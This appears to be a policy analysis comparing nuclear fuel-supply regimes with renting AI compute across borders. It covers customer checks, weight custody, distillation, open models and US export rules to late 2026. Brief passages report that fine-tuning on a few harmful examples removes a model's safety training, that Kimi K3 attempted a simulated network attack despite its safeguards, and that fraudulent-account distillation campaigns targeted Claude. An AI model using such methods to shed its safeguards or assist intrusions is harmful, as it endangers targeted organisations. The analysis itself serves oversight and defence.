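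Under FAS's older and far more sweeping proposal, every country would give up national enrichment, and the producing countries would pay half the cost of enriching fuel. Any state that then started its own plant would "unambiguously be up to no good". On this view, a fuel guarantee is useful even if it dissuades no state from enriching, because it removes the peaceful excuse for doing so. Bushehr's fuel weakened Iran's excuse in this way, and many governments supported sanctions. But Iran could still cite its treaty rights, its planned reactors and the suppliers that had failed it. American support for enrichment in South Korea, and perhaps in Saudi Arabia, makes it harder still to treat a new enrichment plant as proof of bad intentions.

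## How renting compute differs from selling chips

A state that buys reactor fuel holds first fresh and then spent fuel, while a state that rents compute may end up with a complete trained model or only answers to its questions, depending on the service it pays for. A compute supplier can stop a rental within minutes, whereas a seller of fuel or chips cannot stop the buyer from using goods it has already delivered. However, the compute supplier often knows little about what the customer is doing with the machines.

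### Four levels of service

A customer that buys chips outright can train as many models as its electricity supply allows, resell the chips, or lend them to someone the seller doesn't know. After the sale, the seller can influence the customer only through repairs, software updates and future orders.

A customer that rents whole machines runs its own programs on them. When the rental ends, the customer loses access to the machines but keeps every file it has copied from them.

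Under managed training, the provider also runs the training software. The customer uploads data, picks a starting model and adjusts a few settings. Some providers then hand over the weights, while others keep them and let the customer query the finished model. Either way, the provider knows which model it is training. With hosted model access, the provider can refuse individual queries without ending the service.

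Nuclear suppliers offer a comparable range, from centrifuges to electricity.

| Compute service | What the customer decides | What the customer holds afterwards | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | Everything | The chips and every model trained on them | Enrichment technology |
| Whole rented machines | Programs, data and settings | Downloaded files, including weights | Fuel enriched abroad |
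| Managed training | Data and some settings | Weights, or only the right to query the model | A plant the supplier owns and runs |
| Hosted model access | The questions | Answers | Electricity |

Managed training, which Sastry and colleagues do not discuss, resembles a supplier-run plant because the supplier operates the equipment and knows what is being run on it. If the supplier hands over the trained weights, however, managed training is more like an enrichment contract, and resembles one more closely than bare machine rental does.

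### Akkuyu, a supplier's plant on the customer's territory

Turkey's first nuclear power station, Akkuyu, shows how much control a nuclear supplier can keep. Under a 2010 agreement between Russia and Turkey, a Rosatom company designs and builds the four reactors, supplies their fuel, runs them for 60 years and then dismantles the plant, according to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw. Akkuyu is the first nuclear plant to use this model, known as "build-own-operate" (Kahraman's *Evaluating the build-own-operate model for nuclear power plant projects* examines it as a test case). Iran, by contrast, took over its Bushehr reactor two years after it started.

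Turkey will get about a tenth of its electricity from Akkuyu, a nuclear plant it does not own. Rosatom's *First batch of nuclear fuel was delivered to Akkuyu NPP* says that Rosatom owns 100 per cent of the plant and may sell up to 49 per cent, which would leave it with a majority. In 2026 Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said that talks with Turkish investors had intensified because of the Iran war. According to Daily Sabah, he told reporters that events in the Persian Gulf showed countries that they need reliable electricity "under their ownership and on their own territory". Akkuyu is on Turkish territory, but so far Rosatom owns all of it.

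Turkey still has some power over the plant. According to OSW, the project company is registered in Ankara and subject to Turkish law. In November 2026 it was testing the first reactor with dummy fuel, and Likhachev hoped to load real fuel in December, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026). The first fuel reached the site in April 2023, but the company cannot load fuel until the Turkish regulator has inspected the unit and issued a permit. Turkey can therefore stop the plant by refusing a permit, as Russia can by withholding fuel or staff. A foreign-owned data centre in a customer state would put that state's government and the owner's government in a similar position.

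The supplier would take a greater risk with the data centre, though. If Turkey seized Akkuyu, it would gain four reactors and whatever fuel was on the site, but it could not enrich more uranium. A government that seized a data centre would have the chips, which are the equivalent of the centrifuges. If it could get past the access controls and manage without the manufacturer's support, it could use the chips to train models for years.

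### Where the machines are

A provider can rent out whole machines or sell a hosted model's answers from the same building, so the level of service does not determine where the hardware should be. If the building is in the supplier state, that state's government can order the operator to stop, and the customer has no physical access to the chips. If it is in the customer state, that state's police can enter the building. If it is in a third state, that state's government has authority over the building, but the operator's home government and the government that licensed the chips may also claim a say.

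BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, acknowledged in January 2025 that different parties may own a data centre, guard it and own its chips. Others may control the logins or use the computing power. "Foreign-owned" can therefore describe several arrangements, and a supplier government may care more about who controls the logins than who owns the building.

US export rules once depended heavily on where the chips were located. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that an American cloud company could not import new advanced chips into a data centre it owned in China. But a Chinese cloud company could buy the same chips for a data centre in Virginia, because no chip went to China, and then rent them to customers in China. CSET thought the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could arguably have restricted such a sale if Americans took part in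 it, but BIS had not used that power.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) notes that data protection laws and the shorter delay of a nearby data centre also influence which provider a customer chooses. Delay matters when someone is waiting for a model's answer, but it hardly affects a three-month training run. A customer state therefore has a practical reason to want hosted models running nearby, but loses little speed by training in the supplier's country, where the supplier can most easily stop the work.

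### Sold chips and rented compute on four points

Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Janet Egan, then at Harvard, wrote their 2023 paper in response to a BIS request for comments on remote access. It was an early argument for controlling compute rentals differently from chip sales. They compared the two on four points, some of which later US policy has changed.

| Point | Sold chips in 2023 | Rented compute in 2023 | Later change |
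|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Control over the first destination, none over resale | Provider can restrict access by place or jurisdiction | US licensing depends on where the customer's parent company is based |
| End user | Control over the first buyer only | Possible with identity checks | Executive order behind the checks revoked |
| End use | None | Possible, judging by the volume of use | Licensing can apply when the owner of sold chips starts renting them out |
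| Changing or stopping access | None | Possible at any time | Rental keeps its advantage |

Heim and Egan argued that export controls on chips are blunt because a seller cannot take chips back, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A renter gets computing power only from moment to moment. They still advised against cutting off all Chinese customers. They proposed refusing large amounts of compute to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign buyers who need special licences, and widening the restrictions if new models proved dangerous. They expected American developers to build those models first, so that the US government would see the danger in time.

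They also feared that a ban would cost American providers business and encourage China to become self-sufficient. Two months earlier, Egan and Heim (2023) had written in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that easy access keeps developers reliant on American software and gives them less reason to build their own. Egan and Heim draw their precedents from banking, but the United States kept enriched uranium cheap in the 1960s for much the same reason.

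The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was a service outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But in November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chip exports. The rule covers providing large amounts of compute to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A provider therefore cannot comply just by blocking internet addresses in those countries, because the rule also covers a Chinese-owned company in Singapore.

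Heim and Egan expected identity checks on end users to result from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Their entry of "none" for the end use of sold chips also needs a legal qualification. Under the 2026 rule, the owner of exported chips may need a licence if it later rents large amounts of compute to the companies covered, even if it had no part in the original export (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). However, the licence requirement does not let the seller see what the chips are doing. Heim and Egan mentioned controls built into chips, which researchers were still developing, as a possible technical remedy.

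The weakest of the four advantages claimed for renting compute concerns end use. A provider can see how much compute a customer uses, and a very large amount suggests an ambitious project, but the provider cannot tell from the amount what the project is for.

### Checking the customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim adapted these rules for companies that rent out AI chips.

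Suppose a company asks to rent several thousand chips. The provider first verifies the company's identity by collecting proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the directors' names, and checking them against government registers. It also identifies the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The company describes its project in general terms and names anyone it will sublet the machines to.

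Only large users need the full check, so the provider has to keep a running total of each customer's use. It already records chip-hours for billing and can convert them into an estimate of the operations performed. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without having passed the check would lose access. The provider would usually identify large users earlier, because large orders go through its sales staff. In 2023, anyone who wanted more than 512 chips generally had to negotiate.

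The provider then reports customers who match a government's high-risk profile. The profile could include being on a sanctions list, directors with ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. Officials can use the reports to investigate and see who is working on the most advanced systems.

Finally, the provider refuses customers whom the rules exclude, and it must pause or end an existing customer's service if the government orders it to. It records which customers it accepts and rejects so that investigators can check its decisions.

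Banking history suggests that reporting duties achieve little without penalties. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston had to pay $500,000, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

### What billing data reveals and hides

A bill records the type and number of chips and the hours of use. From these the provider can calculate the most operations the customer could have performed. The order usually also specifies how the chips are connected, which helps the provider tell whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one. Training requires thousands of chips with very fast links between them, whereas copies of a finished model can run on small, separate groups of chips.

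A large compute bill could come from training one advanced model, training twenty small ones or running an existing model for millions of users. Even an honest developer's total compute use is a poor guide to how much went into its largest model, since Egan and Heim estimate that development may take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A provider can ask the customer but may be unable to check the answer, because some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

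Heim and Egan list signs that a provider could observe without reading any data. During training, the chips exchange results at regular intervals, and most of the traffic stays inside the cluster. A model that serves the public sends a steady flow of short messages to many internet addresses, and the traffic falls at night. Providers already use similar methods to catch customers who mine cryptocurrency in violation of the terms of service.

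These signs have become harder to interpret since 2023. Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the better ones, and generating those answers is the same kind of work as answering users' questions. Even a reliable test for training would not show whether a model was meant for designing weapons or translating contracts.

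### Shell companies, resellers and split work

An organisation on the Entity List can set up a shell company whose directors have no visible connection to the organisation. Egan and Heim hoped that a US disclosure rule taking effect in January 2024 would help by making companies name the people who ultimately own them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the rule.

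Resellers create a similar problem, though not always intentionally. A reseller rents a large block of machines and sublets it in smaller pieces, so the provider's records list one established company and none of the people using the chips. The provider can ask for the users' names, but it has to trust the reseller's answer. Biden's order had directed the Commerce Department to require foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers.

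Customers can also stay below the threshold by splitting their work. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers spread their money over several days or accounts. A compute customer can rent from several providers, each of which sees only part of the total. Egan and Heim want providers to compare their customers, but US competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. It would identify a customer that used the same name with both providers, but not one that used a different shell company with each.

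Heim and Egan are somewhat reassured that large training runs need a single, tightly connected cluster, which makes it difficult to spread one run over several providers at the same time. Using providers one after another is much easier, because a customer can save a half-trained model, move the files and continue elsewhere.

A state can also gain from renting without deceiving anyone, by sending small, harmless jobs abroad and keeping its own chips for sensitive training. Heim and Egan propose collecting figures every six months on how much compute American providers sell to each region, so that officials would notice a sudden rise in small jobs. Critics of the 2008 US nuclear agreement with India similarly argued that imported fuel for India's power stations would leave more of its own uranium for weapons.

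### A 90-day training run

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and each delivers 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. This is about twice the working speed that Heim and Egan's estimates imply for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × 8 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 = about 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The run would use about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times the figure for GPT-4. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to make American providers report foreign customers who trained large models with a potential for malicious cyber activity. The order initially defined these to include any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The run would not need to be reported because it would reach only 62 per cent of that threshold. The same machines would take about 145 days to reach it.

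| Day | Operations so far | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Equals the figure for GPT-4 |
| 60 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | Two-thirds of the planned run |
| 72 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Warning at 50 per cent of the threshold |
| 90 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | Planned end |
| 116 | 8 × 10²⁵ | Warning at 80 per cent |
| 145 | 10²⁶ | Reporting threshold |

These dates depend on how the provider counts operations, because it bills the 90 days in chip-hours, 21.6 million of them. Suppose each chip can perform at most 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the customer achieves 40 per cent of that, the rate Heim and Egan assume. A provider that counted every hour at full speed would record a total of 10²⁶ operations by day 58, but the actual total would not reach that number until day 145.

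A customer that wanted the full 10²⁶ operations could also rent from three providers for 48 days each. Each provider would count about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to trigger even the first warning.

The 2026 rule avoids this problem by measuring installed capacity instead of accumulated work, so it can apply before any work begins. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data centre or in several linked ones. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. At the working speed Heim and Egan assume, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore also covers many customers who will never train an advanced model.

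If the provider stops access on day 60, perhaps because it has discovered who really owns the customer, the customer loses the last third of the run, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. It also loses the use of 10,000 chips for running the model or training the next one. If it has kept all its files with the provider, it may lose the partly trained model too.

But developers save copies of a model throughout a run so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. A customer that expects to be cut off can download these copies, and stopping the machines does not delete them. A copy saved on day 60 of a longer run would probably be weaker than a model from a run planned for 60 days, because developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights as a run nears its end. A short final stage of training elsewhere could make up much of the difference.

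The customer could also finish the planned training in 30 days with another 10,000 chips, or in 150 days with 2,000. If the provider had stopped the training on day 10, only about a ninth of it would have been done. An identity check that keeps the wrong customer out at the start is therefore worth more than the ability to switch the machines off two months later.

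## What the customer keeps: spent fuel and trained models

A fuel lease ends with the supplier taking the dangerous material away. Compute rental has no such step, because the supplier already has the chips and a customer that sends back its trained model can keep a copy. A supplier that wants control over the model has to arrange it before the customer downloads the weights.

### Why returning a model achieves nothing

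Spent fuel is a by-product that few customers want. Returning it also removes the plutonium it contains, though Bushehr shows that a promised return may never happen. A model's weights, by contrast, are what the customer rented the machines to produce.

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful example because its size is public. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026).

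| | A year's spent fuel from Bushehr | Weights of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 17 tonnes | 1.56 terabytes in 96 files |
| Time needed to copy it | No copy possible | About 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second |
| Equipment needed to use it | A reprocessing plant | A cluster of AI chips |
| Proof that the customer has none left | Inspectors count the fuel assemblies | None |
| Ageing | Half the plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years | Newer models overtake it within months or years |

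A customer could delete its files in front of an inspector, but neither could prove that no other copy existed. Sastry and colleagues found no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Stolen centrifuge blueprints are fairly close, because nobody can recover them either, but a state that has them still needs years to build the plant.

The compute supplier benefits as the customer's trained model ages. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A customer that loses access to new models therefore falls behind, even though its old model still works as well as before.

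### Four ways to keep some control

The strictest option is to let customers run models but not train them. If the provider loads the model itself, it doesn't need to monitor for training, because the customer can only send questions. If the customer rents whole machines, the provider has to tell training from ordinary use, and billing records and network traffic are unreliable evidence for this. The provider could instead physically limit the links between chips, a control that Sastry and colleagues list. This would make large training runs impractical but still let customers run finished models. The customer could not build a model from scratch for its own language or on its own secret data, but it could still modify an existing model, because small adjustments need few chips.

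Many customers will want to train models, so a provider could allow training but keep the finished weights on its own machines. The provider would have to run the training software or control every route by which files can leave, but it would not necessarily have to read the customer's data. The customer would hold a claim to something in another country, much like Iran with its share in Eurodif. If the provider cut it off, the customer would lose the model as well as access to the machines. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store weights at home as a fallback, because a foreign government can close a hosted service.

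Encryption could make custody more acceptable. The weights might run only when both the customer and the provider supply a key, so neither can use them alone. Sastry and colleagues suggest this kind of shared control for approving risky training runs, and it could be extended to finished models. The customer would know the provider wasn't secretly using the model, but would still need the provider's consent for each use.

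Custody also does little about misuse on the provider's own machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo further training through OpenAI's commercial service. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and undermined the model's safety training, even though OpenAI held the weights throughout. A provider that offers custody therefore has to check what customers train models to do. Even with custody, thieves or disloyal employees may copy the weights.

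Limiting downloads is less intrusive, since the provider needs to see only how much data leaves. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, Kimi K3's files would take 156 days to download, much longer than a 90-day rental. The same limit would allow about 2.5 million text answers a day of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, so a customer that only wanted text would hardly notice it. It would hurt a customer that produced video, moved large datasets or wanted to change providers. It would also fail to stop customers from taking small models. A model with 7 billion weights can fit into 3.5 gigabytes, which would take less than nine hours to download.

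The remaining option is to test a model before releasing its weights to the customer. The testers need unrestricted access to the model, so the customer gives up some secrecy and time. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot published the weights four days later, as planned. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

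Unlike those two institutes, a cloud provider could refuse to release weights still on its machines. But it would have to decide which test results justified a refusal, and the customer could change the model after it passed. According to Gomes, the UK institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Testers should therefore judge a model by what it can do without safeguards, a standard that many commercially useful models might fail.

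### Training a new model on another model's answers

These difficulties might persuade a supplier to offer only hosted model access, which resembles selling electricity. But unlike imported electricity, which a country cannot turn into a reactor, a model's answers can help a customer build another model. In this technique, called distillation, the customer sends the stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

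Some companies also distill their competitors' models. The American developer Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax, one of the three companies, redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

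The campaigns grew during 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. These counts are the company's own and do not measure how much the copied models improved. An Anthropic official quoted in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* called the gains "substantial", though the company could not measure them precisely.

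In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further and described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. He thinks answers from leading models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but that losing them would not greatly slow the Chinese companies.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains why the benefit may be limited. He writes that developers use copied answers mainly in an early stage of training, on roughly a million questions. A long period of reinforcement learning follows, and its share of the final performance has grown. The stronger model's written-out reasoning is the valuable part, because answers alone are much harder to learn from.

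Lambert and the agencies also disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert thinks the two models were released too close together for this to have mattered. Benchmarks cannot settle the question. The Washington think tank SCSP estimates that, on one index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by that November. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges that such figures cannot separate copying from Chinese engineers' own progress.

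Providers can make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. The methods include restricting access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so honest customers presumably see less of that reasoning too. Alibaba's accounts had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and a 99 per cent cut would leave about 30,000, enough to collect answers to a million questions in about a month. If Lambert is right about what makes the answers valuable, hiding the reasoning may achieve more than reducing the volume.

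Distillation also requires chips, as Anthropic pointed out in February, so a customer state with only hosted access could collect a model's answers but not train another model on them. It might buy the answers from one provider and rent machines for training from another. Neither provider would see both the collection and the training unless they compared records.

### Models that anyone can download

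A customer may not need to train or copy anything, because some developers publish their weights. Lü Qian (2026), of the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that Moonshot's licence lets developers download, modify and run Kimi K3 on their own machines, and that the model ranked fourth in the world on one broad performance index. No supplier state can end this access, because downloaded copies keep working.

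Running the model still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, which saves computation, but the machines must hold all of them in fast memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. The Chinese columnist Kuaidao Qingyi (2026) puts the cost of the hardware at more than 17 million yuan, roughly $2.4 million, and its power use at nearly 45 kilowatts. That is too much for most small companies but easily within a government's means.

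Sixty-four of Nvidia's H100 chips are also far below the level at which the US rule of November 2026 restricts rentals to Chinese-owned companies. That limit corresponds to about 760 H100s in one data centre, about twelve times as many. The rule is designed to prevent large training runs, and it therefore still allows these companies to rent enough chips to run a model that someone else has already trained.

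Most users of open models will probably rent access anyway, because it is cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a letter from a technology association arguing that cloud companies can keep records and limit usage even when the weights are public. But these controls would apply only to customers that rent, and a state planning something dangerous would have good reason to buy its own 64 chips.

Gomes argues that restricting open models would make matters worse by pushing users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. The evidence includes a smuggling network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before US authorities broke it up in 2025. The case shows that buyers evade controls, but not that misuse would be lower without them. Gomes also accepts that the openness which helps poorer countries lets users remove safeguards. Gomes proposes controls inside the chips,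 which would have to reach hardware already in use.

### Is there an equivalent of fissile material?

Distillation and open weights support a broader objection to borrowing from nuclear policy. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control an input that they can reliably deny to others. Few states can make the material for a bomb, but according to the commentary, AI has no such "excludable" input.

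They consider chips the nearest candidate but doubt that control over them will last. Smugglers already move advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. If freely available models are good enough for most business and military work, states will also have less reason to want the best chips.

The objection is strongest for models that already exist. Sastry and colleagues themselves rate computing power as highly excludable but trained models as only moderately so. They can reply that a chip, unlike a file, serves one user at a time and stops when its owner disconnects it. Kuaidao Qingyi compares having Kimi K3's weights without enough chips to having a recipe without a kitchen. Three days after announcing the model, Moonshot itself stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it lacked enough computing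 power, according to a Yicai headline.

How long chips remain a constraint depends on the task. Gomes cites figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Training also needs less compute over time. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a 90-day run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 of the same chips two years later. By withholding compute, a supplier can delay a customer's progress to a given capability, but probably not for the decades that uranium suppliers have sometimes managed.

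### Which uses a lease still limits

A customer that rents 10,000 chips and runs Kimi K3 on them in groups of 64 can operate 156 copies of the model. If the supplier ends the rental and the customer has only 64 chips of its own, it can operate one copy. The customer still has a model with the same abilities, but can run less than 1 per cent as many copies of it as before.

That loss would be severe for a government that provides AI services to millions of citizens, monitors communications across a whole country or employs thousands of AI agents in research. These activities need many chips for as long as they continue, and so does training a better successor model. The supplier therefore has leverage even if it never recovers any files. The AI Frontiers commentators unintentionally support this conclusion when they write that AI's strategic value is continuous, whereas even one old nuclear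 weapon transforms a state's position. If more computing power brings more benefit, a government that loses most of it is worse off.

The lease offers little protection where one copy of a model is enough to do harm. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding from March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65. A state that wanted help with a few intrusions, or with one difficult step in designing a weapon, could get it from a model running on a small cluster. To prevent that, the supplier would have to keep the weights from the customer, which would work only for abilities that no openly released model already had.

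## Cross-border compute rental in law and practice

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips in other countries. A US rule now requires a licence for large rentals of this kind. In other cases, governments still prefer offering remote access to handing over the technology. American companies are to run data centres in the Gulf for foreign customers, and China has proposed export controls that would still let foreigners use its models over the internet.

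### Why the chip controls did not cover rental

The first controls took effect on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes them as "critical changes" to the rules on exporting advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Sellers needed a licence to ship advanced chips to China. A year later BIS extended the requirement to chips bound for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. Both versions regulated the movement of chips, not remote access to them, such as a company in Shanghai logging into a machine in Jakarta.

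In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 position that selling computing power over a network was not an export. It treated software similarly, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could let foreigners use a program on an American server if they could not download it and received no code or licence key. That reasoning fits hosted model access better than machine rental, because customers who rent machines can download the models they train.

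### What Chinese companies rented

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its most advanced. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought the servers containing them from an American manufacturer and installed them in Jakarta. A month later the Financial Times reported that Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing services into data centres, had about 15,000 Blackwell chips, and that the Chinese technology company Tencent had contracted through an intermediary to use much of their capacity.

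In both cases the arrangement was a rental because a company outside China owned the chips. But a rental can be hard to distinguish from a purchase. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor "on behalf of Alibaba". If a company buys chips only because another has ordered their full output, it looks more like a purchasing agent than a landlord.

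The US government made a more serious accusation against Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in July 2026 that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand" (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also distinguishes the claim that Moonshot bought some systems from the claim that it rented time on others.

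Buying the servers without a licence would have broken US rules. It is less clear whether the access in Thailand did, since BIS's position was that remote access was not an export. The answer may depend on whether the data centre's owner had acquired the chips for Moonshot. BIS takes a strict view of such cases in the text of its 2026 rule, but the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

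### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The Biden administration's last attempt to regulate AI exports was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. Published in January 2025, it covered the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. Sellers could ship advanced chips freely to 18 allies and partners. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained largely barred from buying them. Exports to all other countries required a licence, with an exception for small orders, and each country had an allowance equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027.

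Large cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could avoid most of this paperwork. A company that met security standards could obtain one authorisation to build data centres around the world, provided it kept at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 favoured countries. A government in the middle group would therefore have found it easier to rent from Microsoft or Google than to buy its own chips. This arrangement had the same structure as a fuel-supply policy, although BIS did not present it as one. The service was easy to obtain, while the equipment was rationed and stayed under the control of an approved operator.

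The rule also added a control on the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. A foreign customer that had trained such a model on rented machines in the United States could have needed a licence to take the weights home. This was the only American measure that dealt directly with what a customer keeps after the rental ends.

The rule was never enforced. Chip companies and several partner governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would replace it. At the same time, BIS issued guidance warning that suppliers could need a licence if they knew their chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial rental stayed outside the controls for another 18 months.

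Meanwhile the administration relaxed its policy on sales. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. The Chinese recipient had to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, and shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of the volume sold to American customers. The rule left the Chinese recipient to decide who could log into the machines. It was also nearly the opposite of Heim and Egan's advice, because the buyer would hold hardware that no supplier could switch off.

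### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the 2018 law behind the export controls so that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled chip over a network, as it already regulates the chip's shipment. It would not itself require anyone to get a licence. BIS would still have to decide which customers and what amounts of computing power to cover, and whether the cloud provider had to apply.

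The bill had not become law by 4 December, but language with the same aim had reached the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed several chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval they needed to join the package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The act also contains language against Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, which Senator Dave McCormick supports. Another measure, the Chip Security Act, would require tracking of the location or inventory of chips shipped abroad.

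New legislation would matter even though BIS has now acted without it. BIS regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it based its rule on the chips that go into a data centre rather than on customers' remote access to them. The rule therefore does not cover a chip that has never left the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The House bill could cover this, because it applies to access by a foreign person wherever the chip is. If the final defence bill covers only overseas data centres, the exception for those in the United States will remain.

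### Who needs a licence since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two licence requirements that can apply to the same purchase. One depends on the country the chips are going to, and the other depends on who will use them. The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 1,000 Blackwell chips and rent half of them to a Chinese-owned developer. BIS has singled out Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as likely routes for diversion, so the seller needs a licence to ship any of the chips to Malaysia, whoever rents them. If the buyer had its headquarters in the United States, this licence requirement would not apply, but the seller would have to report the transaction.

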